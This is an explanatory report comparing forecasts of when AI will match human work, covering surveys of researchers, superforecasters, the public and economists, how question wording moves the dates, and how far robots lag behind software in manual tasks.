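In the latest figures, from 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a 50% date of September 2027 for the easier question. The 25% date was 23 September 2026, which is odd because it had already passed. Perhaps some users believe an existing system qualifies and Metaculus has yet to recognise it. Otherwise, many of the forecasts being counted must be out of date.

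The 2022 tournament provides a rough test of how much it matters that Metaculus users are self-selected. Three of its four conditions for advanced AI closely resembled the Metaculus ones. The fourth was an Atari game instead of the robot, which should have made the tournament's date earlier. Yet on 31 October 2022 the superforecasters' date was 2060 and that of Metaculus users was 2040. One tournament team noticed the gap and concluded that Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it is to combine several abilities in one system. Two groups of outsiders with the same public information therefore differed by at least 20 years on nearly the same question. The superforecasters have since moved towards the Metaculus date, but the question is still open and either group's 2022 forecast could prove closer.

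### Forecasters who specialise in AI

Samotsvety, Lifland's forecasting team, has studied AI much more closely than most superforecasters. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, according to Hadshar. 80,000 Hours puts the 2030 figure at about 28%. The team defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts, so its forecast also left out manual work. Linear interpolation between Hadshar's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives a 50% chance by about 2042, 18 years before the tournament superforecasters' date for advanced AI.

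The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out and Samotsvety made its forecast afterwards, which may explain some of the difference. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's dates were considerably later in 2022. Knowledge of AI may also explain some of the difference. But people who already think AI matters are the most likely to spend years studying it, and the same selection affects laboratory staff. Samotsvety's early dates are also not fully independent of the trend models, because Lifland worked on *AI 2027* too.

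## What the public and economists say

In surveys from 2017 and 2018, laypeople expected machines to match human workers more than twenty years sooner than AI researchers did. In spring 2026, members of the public gave a later date than experts for a narrower milestone, when AI can manage software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The public expected this in 2037, and the experts expected it in 2030.

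### The same question for laypeople and experts

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh asked three groups when a computer would match a typical person at most human professions. Müller and Bostrom had used the same definition, which is closer than the AI Impacts definitions to describing a machine that can learn most jobs. The respondents were 200 people who had published papers at two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 548 readers of an article on The Conversation, a news website where academics write.

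| Chance that the machine exists | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The latest year respondents could choose was 2100, and the only options beyond it were "after 2100" and "never", so the experts' 90% dates depend on an assumption about how long after 2100 respondents meant. The 50% dates don't depend on this assumption, and the readers' 50% date was 22 years earlier than the AI experts'.

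Walsh also asked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The readers chose 36.5 on average, the AI experts 31.1 and the robotics experts 29. People who chose more occupations tended to give earlier dates. But the readers were not typical of the public. About 85% had a degree, and they had come to the survey from an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, which may have made rapid progress seem more likely.

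For *Artificial intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults how likely it was that within 10, 20 and 50 years machines would "perform almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to GovAI's chapter on these forecasts, *High-level machine intelligence*. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers by AI Impacts' method, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016.

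The researchers were forecasting HLMI, which is harder to achieve than the AI the public was asked about. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this difference explains a 35-year gap. They cite a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027. But the pilot described a system with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is also easier to achieve than HLMI, so the difference in definitions could still explain the gap. Walsh's survey is better evidence that laypeople expected such machines sooner, because all three of his groups had the same definition.

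The answer format may have made the American date too early. A person with no idea might say 50% for the first year on the list because it sounds neutral, and the analysts would then record a forecast that the machine is ten years away. Half of the respondents gave a figure between 30% and 70% for 2028, which is consistent with many of them being unsure. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median of 50% by 2028, only slightly below everyone else.

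### Early on one question, late on another

In the spring 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI to do the eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the public expected this by 2037. The groups nearly agreed, though, on how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median member of the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

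The public's two medians are hard to reconcile. They imply that AI would go from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months and then need another ten years to get from 3 to 8. The second step is

$$\log_2\frac{8}{3} \approx 1.4$$

doublings, or one about every seven years. People often underestimate exponential growth, but that can't be the whole reason, because even a straight line would reach eight hours in 2029. Either the public expected progress to slow down sharply after 2026, or many people answered the second question without thinking about the first.

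Laypeople can give early dates in answer to a general question partly because they don't know the terms. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, asked Americans when three kinds of AI would arrive, without defining the terms. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives medians of two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. Most researchers would call a system AGI only if it were roughly at human level, so the respondents probably understood the term differently.

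People can also answer a general question from headlines and films, which are little help with a specific one, such as estimating the length of software tasks that AI can complete. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* lists science fiction and mass media among the influences on public opinion.

Laypeople also disagree about what AI can do now. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 30% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than the average college professor, and 29% said it was worse. Those who said it was better have little reason to think human-level AI is decades away.

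A person can consistently forecast an early date for HLMI and a late one for a specific technical milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that a forecaster can expect fast progress on AI tests and still expect HLMI late, if the tests are a poor measure of how much progress is still needed. A layperson could believe the reverse, that HLMI will come early even if progress on the tests is slow. Most people can't do an expert's eight-hour software task, so a machine could match a typical worker at most jobs without being able to do one either.

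Results can also depend on whom a survey samples. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute gave the same survey to 1,099 Americans who closely matched the census and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the items. In the Prolific sample 64% had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% in the other, but differences in age, income and experience of AI explained little of the gap in attitudes.

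LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, whose answers the organisers reweight to match the national population. They are cautious about AI on broad questions as well. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, they averaged 7.25 and the experts 8.06, so the contrast between general and technical questions is only part of the explanation. AI researchers' date for HLMI also moved 19 years earlier between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, which alone would have closed much of the old gap.

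### Recent polls

Most national polls don't include a question about when machines will match people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), for example, reports whether respondents expect AI's effects over the next 20 years to be good or bad.

A Swedish survey did ask for a date and included physical work. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) wrote to a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024 and received 1,026 replies. They asked whether AI development would produce "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Of the 938 people with usable answers, 71.6% said it would not. The rest chose a period, with a median of a little over ten years, or about 2035. The abstract describes these expectations as lying beyond 20 years, but only 5.4% of the sample chose that option.

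The yes-or-no format may make the public look more divided and doubtful than it is. A Swede who thinks such machines have a 40% chance of ever existing has to answer "will not", while an AI researcher with the same view would be counted as 40% in the average of an AI Impacts survey. "All types of jobs" is also a demanding standard, and researchers too give much later dates for every occupation than for every task. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave about the same dates as everyone else.

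YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* asks how capable people think AI will be "a decade from now" at specific kinds of work, compared with people who do that work professionally. For creating software, 44% expected AI to be better than the professionals and 19% expected it to be worse. For diagnosing medical conditions, 32% expected it to be better and 32% expected it to be worse. These answers are far more moderate than either the two-year median for AGI or the Swedish majority's "will not".

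People are more pessimistic when asked about employment. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of jobs in the country, and 65% expected a decrease. Gallup (2026) found that more Americans than in past years expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. People can expect job losses without expecting human-level machines. In Sweden, 40.9% of respondents expected AI to cause a very large increase in unemployment, but only 28.4% thought it would ever be able to do every job.

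### Economists and three versions of 2030

Economists expect much smaller changes in employment, even if AI improves very quickly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three possible states of AI in 2030 and asked how likely each was to be the closest match to reality.

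| Scenario | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as fast as people; taxis drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | Surpasses every freelance software engineer | Can help in any home or factory in the world |

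An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of people today. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to describing machines that can do most jobs, including manual ones.

The average economist gave the rapid scenario 14% and the moderate one 47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The combined figure was 61% for economists, 62% for AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters. The 14% is not quite the chance that such robots will exist by 2030, because a world that fell somewhat short of the rapid scenario could still resemble it more than the moderate one.

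Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within each group than between the groups. The economists gave almost the same answer as the AI experts. One reason may be that these economists knew more about AI than most of their profession, since the team recruited many of them for their work on AI or technological change.

The team measured the effect on work by labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in the United States in 2025. The median respondent in every group expected only a small decline, like the one an ageing population would cause anyway. If the rapid scenario came true, the economists expected 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They were much less sure of these figures, and their 80% interval for 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

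Participation understates job losses because people who lose a job and look for another still count as participating. But the economists' unemployment forecast for the rapid scenario was also modest, at 6%. By contrast, Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

### Why capable machines might not empty workplaces

Economists distinguish between what machines can do and how they affect employment, because the effects often take decades to follow. Several wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers were in wide use for many years before productivity rose. Others pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that businesses need time to fit new tools into their work.

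Automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. If software takes over the quotes, orders and paperwork that fill two days of an electrician's week, the electrician can wire houses for five days instead of three. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, there will be at least as many electricians as before. Standard economic models don't predict whether employment rises or falls in the short run, and many predict no change in the long run.

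These arguments are strong for 2030, which is too soon for most firms to reorganize around new machines. They are weaker for 2050 if the rapid scenario comes true. People had to install and operate electric motors and computers, but robots that could work in any factory could also build and install more robots. They could do the electrician's three days of wiring too. Some of the economists accepted this, and wrote that rapid progress might lead large numbers of people to leave the workforce.

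Published estimates of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance if AI can broadly replace human labour. In Karger and colleagues' own survey, experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they expected it to arrive at different times. An economist who forecasts steady employment may therefore still expect such AI soon.

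### What lay opinion is worth

Laypeople mostly have no shares in AI companies or research grants to protect, and they know their own jobs well. But asking a nurse when machines will do all jobs makes little use of what the nurse knows about nursing. Forecasts would probably be more useful if researchers asked people about their own work, one task at a time.

The forecast by Walsh's readers also looks better now than it did in 2017. Their 50% date was 2039, and the latest AI Impacts survey gives 2042 for a harder test, so researchers' forecasts have moved most of the way towards theirs. This would vindicate the readers only if the researchers' new date turns out to be right, and even then the readers might have reached a good date because of a poker story.

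The public's 59% for moderate or rapid progress is close to the experts' 62%, but this is weak evidence that the public knows as much as the experts. Someone who knew nothing and split the probability equally among the three scenarios would have given moderate or rapid progress 67%. Agreement is also common when nobody has good evidence. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public how likely AI was to have subjective experience by 2100, and both groups' average answer was 71%.

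The main reason for doubt is that lay answers depend so much on the question. They range from two years for an undefined AGI to "will not" for machines that do all types of jobs, and few people can have a settled belief that fits both. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Progress should have seemed slow to Americans if they had firmly believed in 2018 that human-level machines had an even chance of arriving by 2026.

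The public's expectations can affect when machines come into use, even if they poorly predict when a laboratory will build the machines. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that such expectations influence which technologies people adopt, what they invest in and what they study. A school-leaver who believes robots will soon wire houses may decide against training as an electrician, and a shortage of electricians would give builders a reason to buy the robots sooner.

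## How the wording of the question moves the date

AI researchers' answers also change with the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one random group of them when machines could do every task, and another when machines could do every occupation. The first group forecast a 50% chance by 2047, and the second by 2116. The groups differed only by chance, so almost all of that 69-year gap must come from the questions. In Walsh's survey, where laypeople, AI experts and robotics experts answered the same question, the largest gap between groups was 26 years.

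### Every task and every occupation

Both questions were about feasibility and excluded work that calls for a human as such, but Grace and colleagues list several differences.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Whatever the occupation, someone could build machines that do it better than people and at lower cost |
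| Stated assumption | Science continues without major negative disruption | None |
| Questions just before it | None about occupations | When machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then an occupation the respondent expects to be among the last |
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% date | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks. An electrician inspects the house, prices the job, pulls cable, tests the circuits and explains the result to the owner. Fitting these tasks together by deciding what to do next is also a task. If machines can do every one of these tasks better and more cheaply than people, they can do the electrician's job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because "every task" may include things that nobody does for a living and FAOL requires only that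 the machines "could be built".

The forecasts have come out in the opposite order in every round.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears in the raw answers, so the curves that analysts fit to those answers don't create it. In Adamczewski's tables of the raw 2023 answers, the median respondent who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away.

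The gap in years exaggerates how far apart the two groups' beliefs are. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL forecasts form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. Their average rises very slowly, from 20% in 2051 to 80% in 2843. Because the curve is so flat, a few respondents changing their minds can move the 50% date by decades. That may be why the FAOL date became 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then 13.

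### Why occupations get the later date

The two dates are hard to reconcile. HLMI covers AI research and robot design, so from 2047 machines would do that work better and more cheaply than people, yet at least one occupation could not be fully automated until 2116. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wonders whether respondents expect people to have such machines and "sit on that for several generations". He suspects that they chose not to think about it too hard. But different people gave the two dates, so no respondent had to notice the contradiction.

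The questions about single jobs probably account for much of the gap. Just before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to think of an occupation that would take longest to automate and estimate when machines could do it. Anyone who had just answered "judge, 100 years" could hardly give an earlier date for FAOL. HLMI also requires machines to master the hardest task, but the survey didn't ask the HLMI group to think of one. If this explanation is right, the FAOL group may have given the more careful answer, and 2047 may be too early for HLMI. But the exercise could also have made people dwell on jobs such as judging, where much of the resistance to machines comes from a preference for humans, which the instructions told respondents to ignore.

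The assumption about science explains much less. Only the FAOL group had to allow for a war or some other disaster that stops research. Suppose that the two events are really the same, and let $d$ be the chance of a disruption by 2051. HLMI has at least a 50% chance by then if nothing disrupts science, while FAOL has 20%, so

$$0.20 \;\ge\; (1-d)\times 0.50$$

and $d$ must be at least 60%. Some researchers may be that gloomy about the next few decades, but it seems very unlikely that the average respondent is.

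Respondents may also have understood an occupation as more than its tasks. "Electrician" suggests a person with a licence, customers and legal responsibility for the wiring, so it is easy to confuse when a machine could do the work with when electricians will be gone. Even specialists like Sarma and colleagues made this mistake when they described FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Respondents with only a minute or two could easily have done the same, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. If many did, 2116 is partly a forecast of when people will stop working.

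AI Impacts has never varied these features one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the gap each one explains. Portfolio reports that the team behind the latest round is still unsure of the size of the gap but thinks the definitions and wording explain part of it.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

AI Impacts also randomly varied the answer format. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached a 50% chance after 17 years among respondents who named years and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities. The raw median answers from 2023 differ just as much.

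| Respondents who named years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance: 5 years | Within 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance: 20 years | Within 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance: 50 years | Within 40 years: 50% |

Either format could distort the answers. A respondent who has to name a year for 90% can't easily say that the machine may never exist, because any year implies that it will become 90% likely at some point. This respondent probably also fills in the 10% year first, writes something like "5", and then adds too little for the later dates. A respondent who has to give probabilities can easily enter 0%, but may assume that the years on the form cover the period the survey's designers consider sensible. Someone with no firm view might spread the answers over the lower half of the scale, and the medians of 10%, 30% and 50% look rather like that.

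The effect also appears in questions about familiar jobs. When the question was about retail salespeople, the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50%. Of those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Other groups may not react to the format as researchers do, so halving every date that comes from fixed years may not correct for its effect. The 2018 survey of Americans did not use the other format, so the size and direction of the effect on its respondents are unknown. Fixed years may even have made their date too early.

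Wording is less of a problem when comparing forecasts over time. In 2023, the question format that tends to produce later dates gave an estimate of 34 years. That was still less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, so researchers did move towards earlier dates.

### One forecast from two questions

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, giving each wording equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073, and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises against quoting the 2073 date alone. The middle half of respondents gave chances of 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103.

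His best argument is that people who cite the results usually report only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. He checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts itself once encouraged this habit, and it concedes in its summary of the previous round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), that the headline date "biasedly" leaves out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski also points out that everybody already merges the two answer formats, whose results differ by a factor of two, so anyone who objects to merging on principle would have to separate those as well.

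On the other hand, the equal weights are arbitrary. If AI Impacts added another question about occupations and Adamczewski weighted all three equally, the combined date would move later even though no researcher had changed their mind. And if respondents understood FAOL as the disappearance of human jobs, the combined forecast mixes two different events and doesn't predict the date of either.

Adamczewski also uses the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, which pulls the 20% and 80% dates closer together. As a result, his combined 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 2110 that the published method gives for HLMI alone, even though he has added the much later FAOL answers. Comparing those two dates therefore doesn't show how the occupation question affects the forecast.

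A newspaper with room for one sentence would mislead readers less by giving the combined range than by giving 2047. The range is less useful for comparing researchers with founders or superforecasters, because neither founders nor superforecasters have answered the FAOL question. Adamczewski acknowledges a more sceptical reading, on which expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" until someone chooses a wording. That reading fits FAOL rather well but HLMI less well, since the HLMI date has kept moving in one direction as AI has improved.

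### What 23% of a panel means

The people who report a survey can also misread its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on LEAP stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030. A footnote described a third question, about the probability that the panel would choose it. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that the same person should answer these questions differently.

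In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of announcing it if it doesn't. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

so an expert who believes 23% should answer 36%.

The best prediction for a share of votes depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the expert expects 90% of panellists to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the weighted average, 36%. With absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

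Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and ended without a reminder of what panellists were being asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said that he had misread it. The published 23% therefore mixes some panellists' beliefs about AI with others' guesses about a vote, and no calculation can separate the two.

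The Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organisers a result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that the format is useful even with a stubborn panellist who would call any outcome rapid, because it asks him to predict what his peers will say. He also thought the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which has other support. titotal accepts that last point, but replies that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, so people were likely to quote this one.

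titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly, and then to ask separately how the panel will vote. That seems plainly better. The Institute could still score the second answer, and the gap between the two would show how far each expert trusts the panel. It wouldn't fix another problem, which a commenter on the post raises. Even the "slow" scenario has household robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030, and panellists who expected less than that had no lower option. Calling that much progress "slow" may lead people to expect more of it.

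### With the question held fixed

Groups answering the same question still disagree, but usually by much less than 69 years. Superforecasters and experts were 14 years apart in the 2022 tournament and three years apart in LEAP. Individual researchers answering the same question differ more than these groups do.

Wording explains only part of why laboratory leaders expect human-level AI sooner than researchers do. Leaders usually name a year, so the fairest comparison is with the researchers who also named one, whose HLMI forecast reached 50% in about 2040. That is seven years earlier than the published date but still more than a decade after the leaders' 2027 to 2029. Some of the remaining gap must come from physical tasks, which HLMI includes and most leaders leave out, and some from the researchers having answered in 2023. The rest is probably real disagreement about AI.

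An experiment could show how much of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts is real and how much comes from the wording. Researchers, laboratory staff, superforecasters, economists and members of the public would all forecast the same thing, the arrival of a single system that can learn most human jobs, including manual ones. The organisers would decide at random whether each person names years or gives probabilities, whether questions about single jobs come first, and whether the no-disruption assumption applies. With 1,580 researchers, as in the latest AI Impacts survey, about 200 would see each of the eight versions, and any one comparison would have about 790 in each group. LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, so each would have to answer several versions, some months apart.

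The Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts, superforecasters and the public when they expect AGI. To run this test, it would mainly need to recruit more laboratory staff and randomise the wording. If laboratory staff gave earlier dates than academics in all eight versions of the question, the two groups would really disagree about AI. If they gave earlier dates only when asked to name a year, the question format would be the more likely cause of the gap.

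## How far physical work lags behind mental work

Laboratory leaders mostly give dates for mental work, while the AI Impacts definitions also cover manual work. Comparing the two sets of forecasts requires estimating how long robots will take to catch up with software, and those estimates differ widely. Investors have told Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, that humanoid robots will take over most human jobs in two years. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this even within decades.

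### What a body adds to the problem

Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that what is easy for people can be hard for machines. Programmers could fairly easily make a computer play draughts like an adult, but they could hardly give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He thought evolution explained this. Animals have been seeing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so good that people don't notice using them. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. An electrician may find it harder to understand a circuit diagram than to feel for a loose cable behind a wall, but an engineer building a robot electrician would find the cable harder. Moravec's observation is a reason to expect machines to master manual work later than mental work, but it doesn't show how much later.

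Much of the difficulty of physical work for machines is in the hands. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and needs about four times as long. Most robots have only a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

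Robots also have much less training data than language models. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train one of Meta's language models with the one million recorded episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data. The units differ, but if each episode lasts 10 to 30 seconds, the collection amounts to roughly 2,800 to 8,300 hours, or about one and a half to four years of full-time work. An apprentice electrician may train for as long, but starts with many years of practice using their hands. Companies could also collect text that people had mostly written for their own reasons, whereas somebody usually has to pay for robot data.

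A mistake by a robot can injure someone. Doubling a walking robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks calculates that its motors then need eight times the energy to keep it balanced. It would fall with 16 times the energy, because it also has twice as far to fall. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, but a robot can't help someone out of bed from that distance. Wheels would remove much of the danger, but wheeled robots can't climb into a loft.

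Batteries limit robots too. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's 2026 assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but cope badly with slopes and rough ground.

### What robots can do in 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, counting only robots that work without human control. The table gives some of their findings. Many of the success rates come from the companies that make the robots, and the warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists.

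| Task | Success | Speed compared with a person | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Commercial use |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration | 4 times slower | Works in the laboratory |
| Folding clothes | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 to 10 times slower, or more | Works in the laboratory |
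| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | 5 times slower | Serious limits in the laboratory |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Separate parts of the job only | Up to 4 times slower, or more | Serious limits in the laboratory |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Positions one kind of plank while a person drives the screws | – | Early research |

Robots do well in places that engineers can arrange to suit them, such as warehouses. They also do well at getting from place to place, which takes less precision than handling objects, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Self-driving cars are already a business in several cities, but no robot can do electrical wiring.

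Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, which is a robot's ability to use a skill on new objects or in a new place without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task that its developers trained it to do, in the room where they trained it. That may be good enough for a factory owner, but a robot doing an electrician's job would have to work in a different house every week.

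In their assessment, the task closest to an electrician's work is connecting the cables inside a computer case, which no robot has attempted in full. One robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables, which twist and sag, are much harder. The battery manufacturer CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed, but those sockets are easy to reach. SemiAnalysis' 2025 ranking of robot skills, *Robotics levels of autonomy*, put driving a screw onto the correct threads among the abilities still in research.

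Newer results are better, at least for laundry. *Actuate 2026 takeaways*, the blogger kylegetsiv's notes from a robotics conference, reports that Sunday Robotics' system succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts with nine types of garment. The attempts took place in 31 homes that were new to the system, with no adjustments for any of them, so this is good evidence that the skill transfers to new homes. But kylegetsiv also reports that robots without training for a particular task can still act on their own for only seconds at a time.

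Folding laundry may also make robots look more capable than they are. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, warns in IEEE Spectrum against assuming that a robot able to fold laundry can do anything. Folding a towel takes little force and only a simple pinch grip, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. Stripping a cable and tightening a terminal require a much more capable hand.

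### The case for a short lag

The best-known early forecast is Elon Musk's date for Tesla's Optimus robot, the end of 2027. Another comes from a commenter on Brooks's essay who apparently works at Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit. The commenter describes a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely work outside its enclosure beside people in industry, and calls that timeline conservative.

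Other makers have published ambitions that are harder to test. Figure plans to build a complete humanoid, give it human-like manipulation and put it into the workforce, but the plan as Brooks quotes it gives no dates for these steps. Figure's chief executive argues that one general robot could replace millions of specialised ones. 1X offers its Neo robot for $20,000, or $500 a month, but Rivière and Denain note that Neo's plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous.

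The way robots now learn is better evidence for a short lag. Developers used to train a robot from scratch for each task. Increasingly, they start with a large model that has already learned from images, text, simulations or other robots, then train it further on the task they want. Language models went through a similar change in the last decade, shortly before they started improving very quickly. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. On nearly every task, the pretrained model did at least as well as models trained from scratch for a single task.

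Pretraining also seems to help with transfer. The company Physical Intelligence trained a bedroom-tidying robot on data from about 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, it did almost as well as a version trained in those homes, though it often needed more than one try. The company's robots also attempted tasks from a challenge that Holson set for humanoids. They succeeded about 52% of the time, with less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks. In one task, a robot turned a key in a lock, which Holson considers extremely hard to do without sensing force.

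If every new manual skill needs only a few hours of data, a machine that can learn most jobs could follow quite soon after the first useful robots. The evidence doesn't yet show that so little data is enough. A 52% success rate is too low for paid work, and the robot with the key may work only on the locks it trained on. The robots that businesses rely on today mostly do simpler tasks, for which purpose-built systems already work well.

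Progress in mental work might also shorten the lag. *The industrial explosion* argues that once AI can do all cognitive labour, it could direct human workers well enough to raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories could then double their own number about once a year. The argument is about mass production, and it rests on the assumption that AI will by then have designed robots able to do the work.

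### The case for decades

Brooks's main argument concerns the data that robots learn from. He points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded after engineers had found a good way to represent the data, although all three seem to have learned directly from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to carry voices over a wire. Image systems keep neighbouring points of a picture together and look for the same pattern everywhere, a design inspired by studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models use writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance.

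Tesla and Figure say they are training their humanoids mainly on video of people at work. Brooks thinks video leaves out what matters most, which is touch, and there is no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks (2026) adds in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

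A reader of the essay objected that sceptics once made a similar argument about language, saying that a machine could never master words without access to the things they refer to, and were largely wrong, as the success of language models showed. The reader conceded that the models had the whole internet to learn from and that no similar store of data exists for hands. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires.

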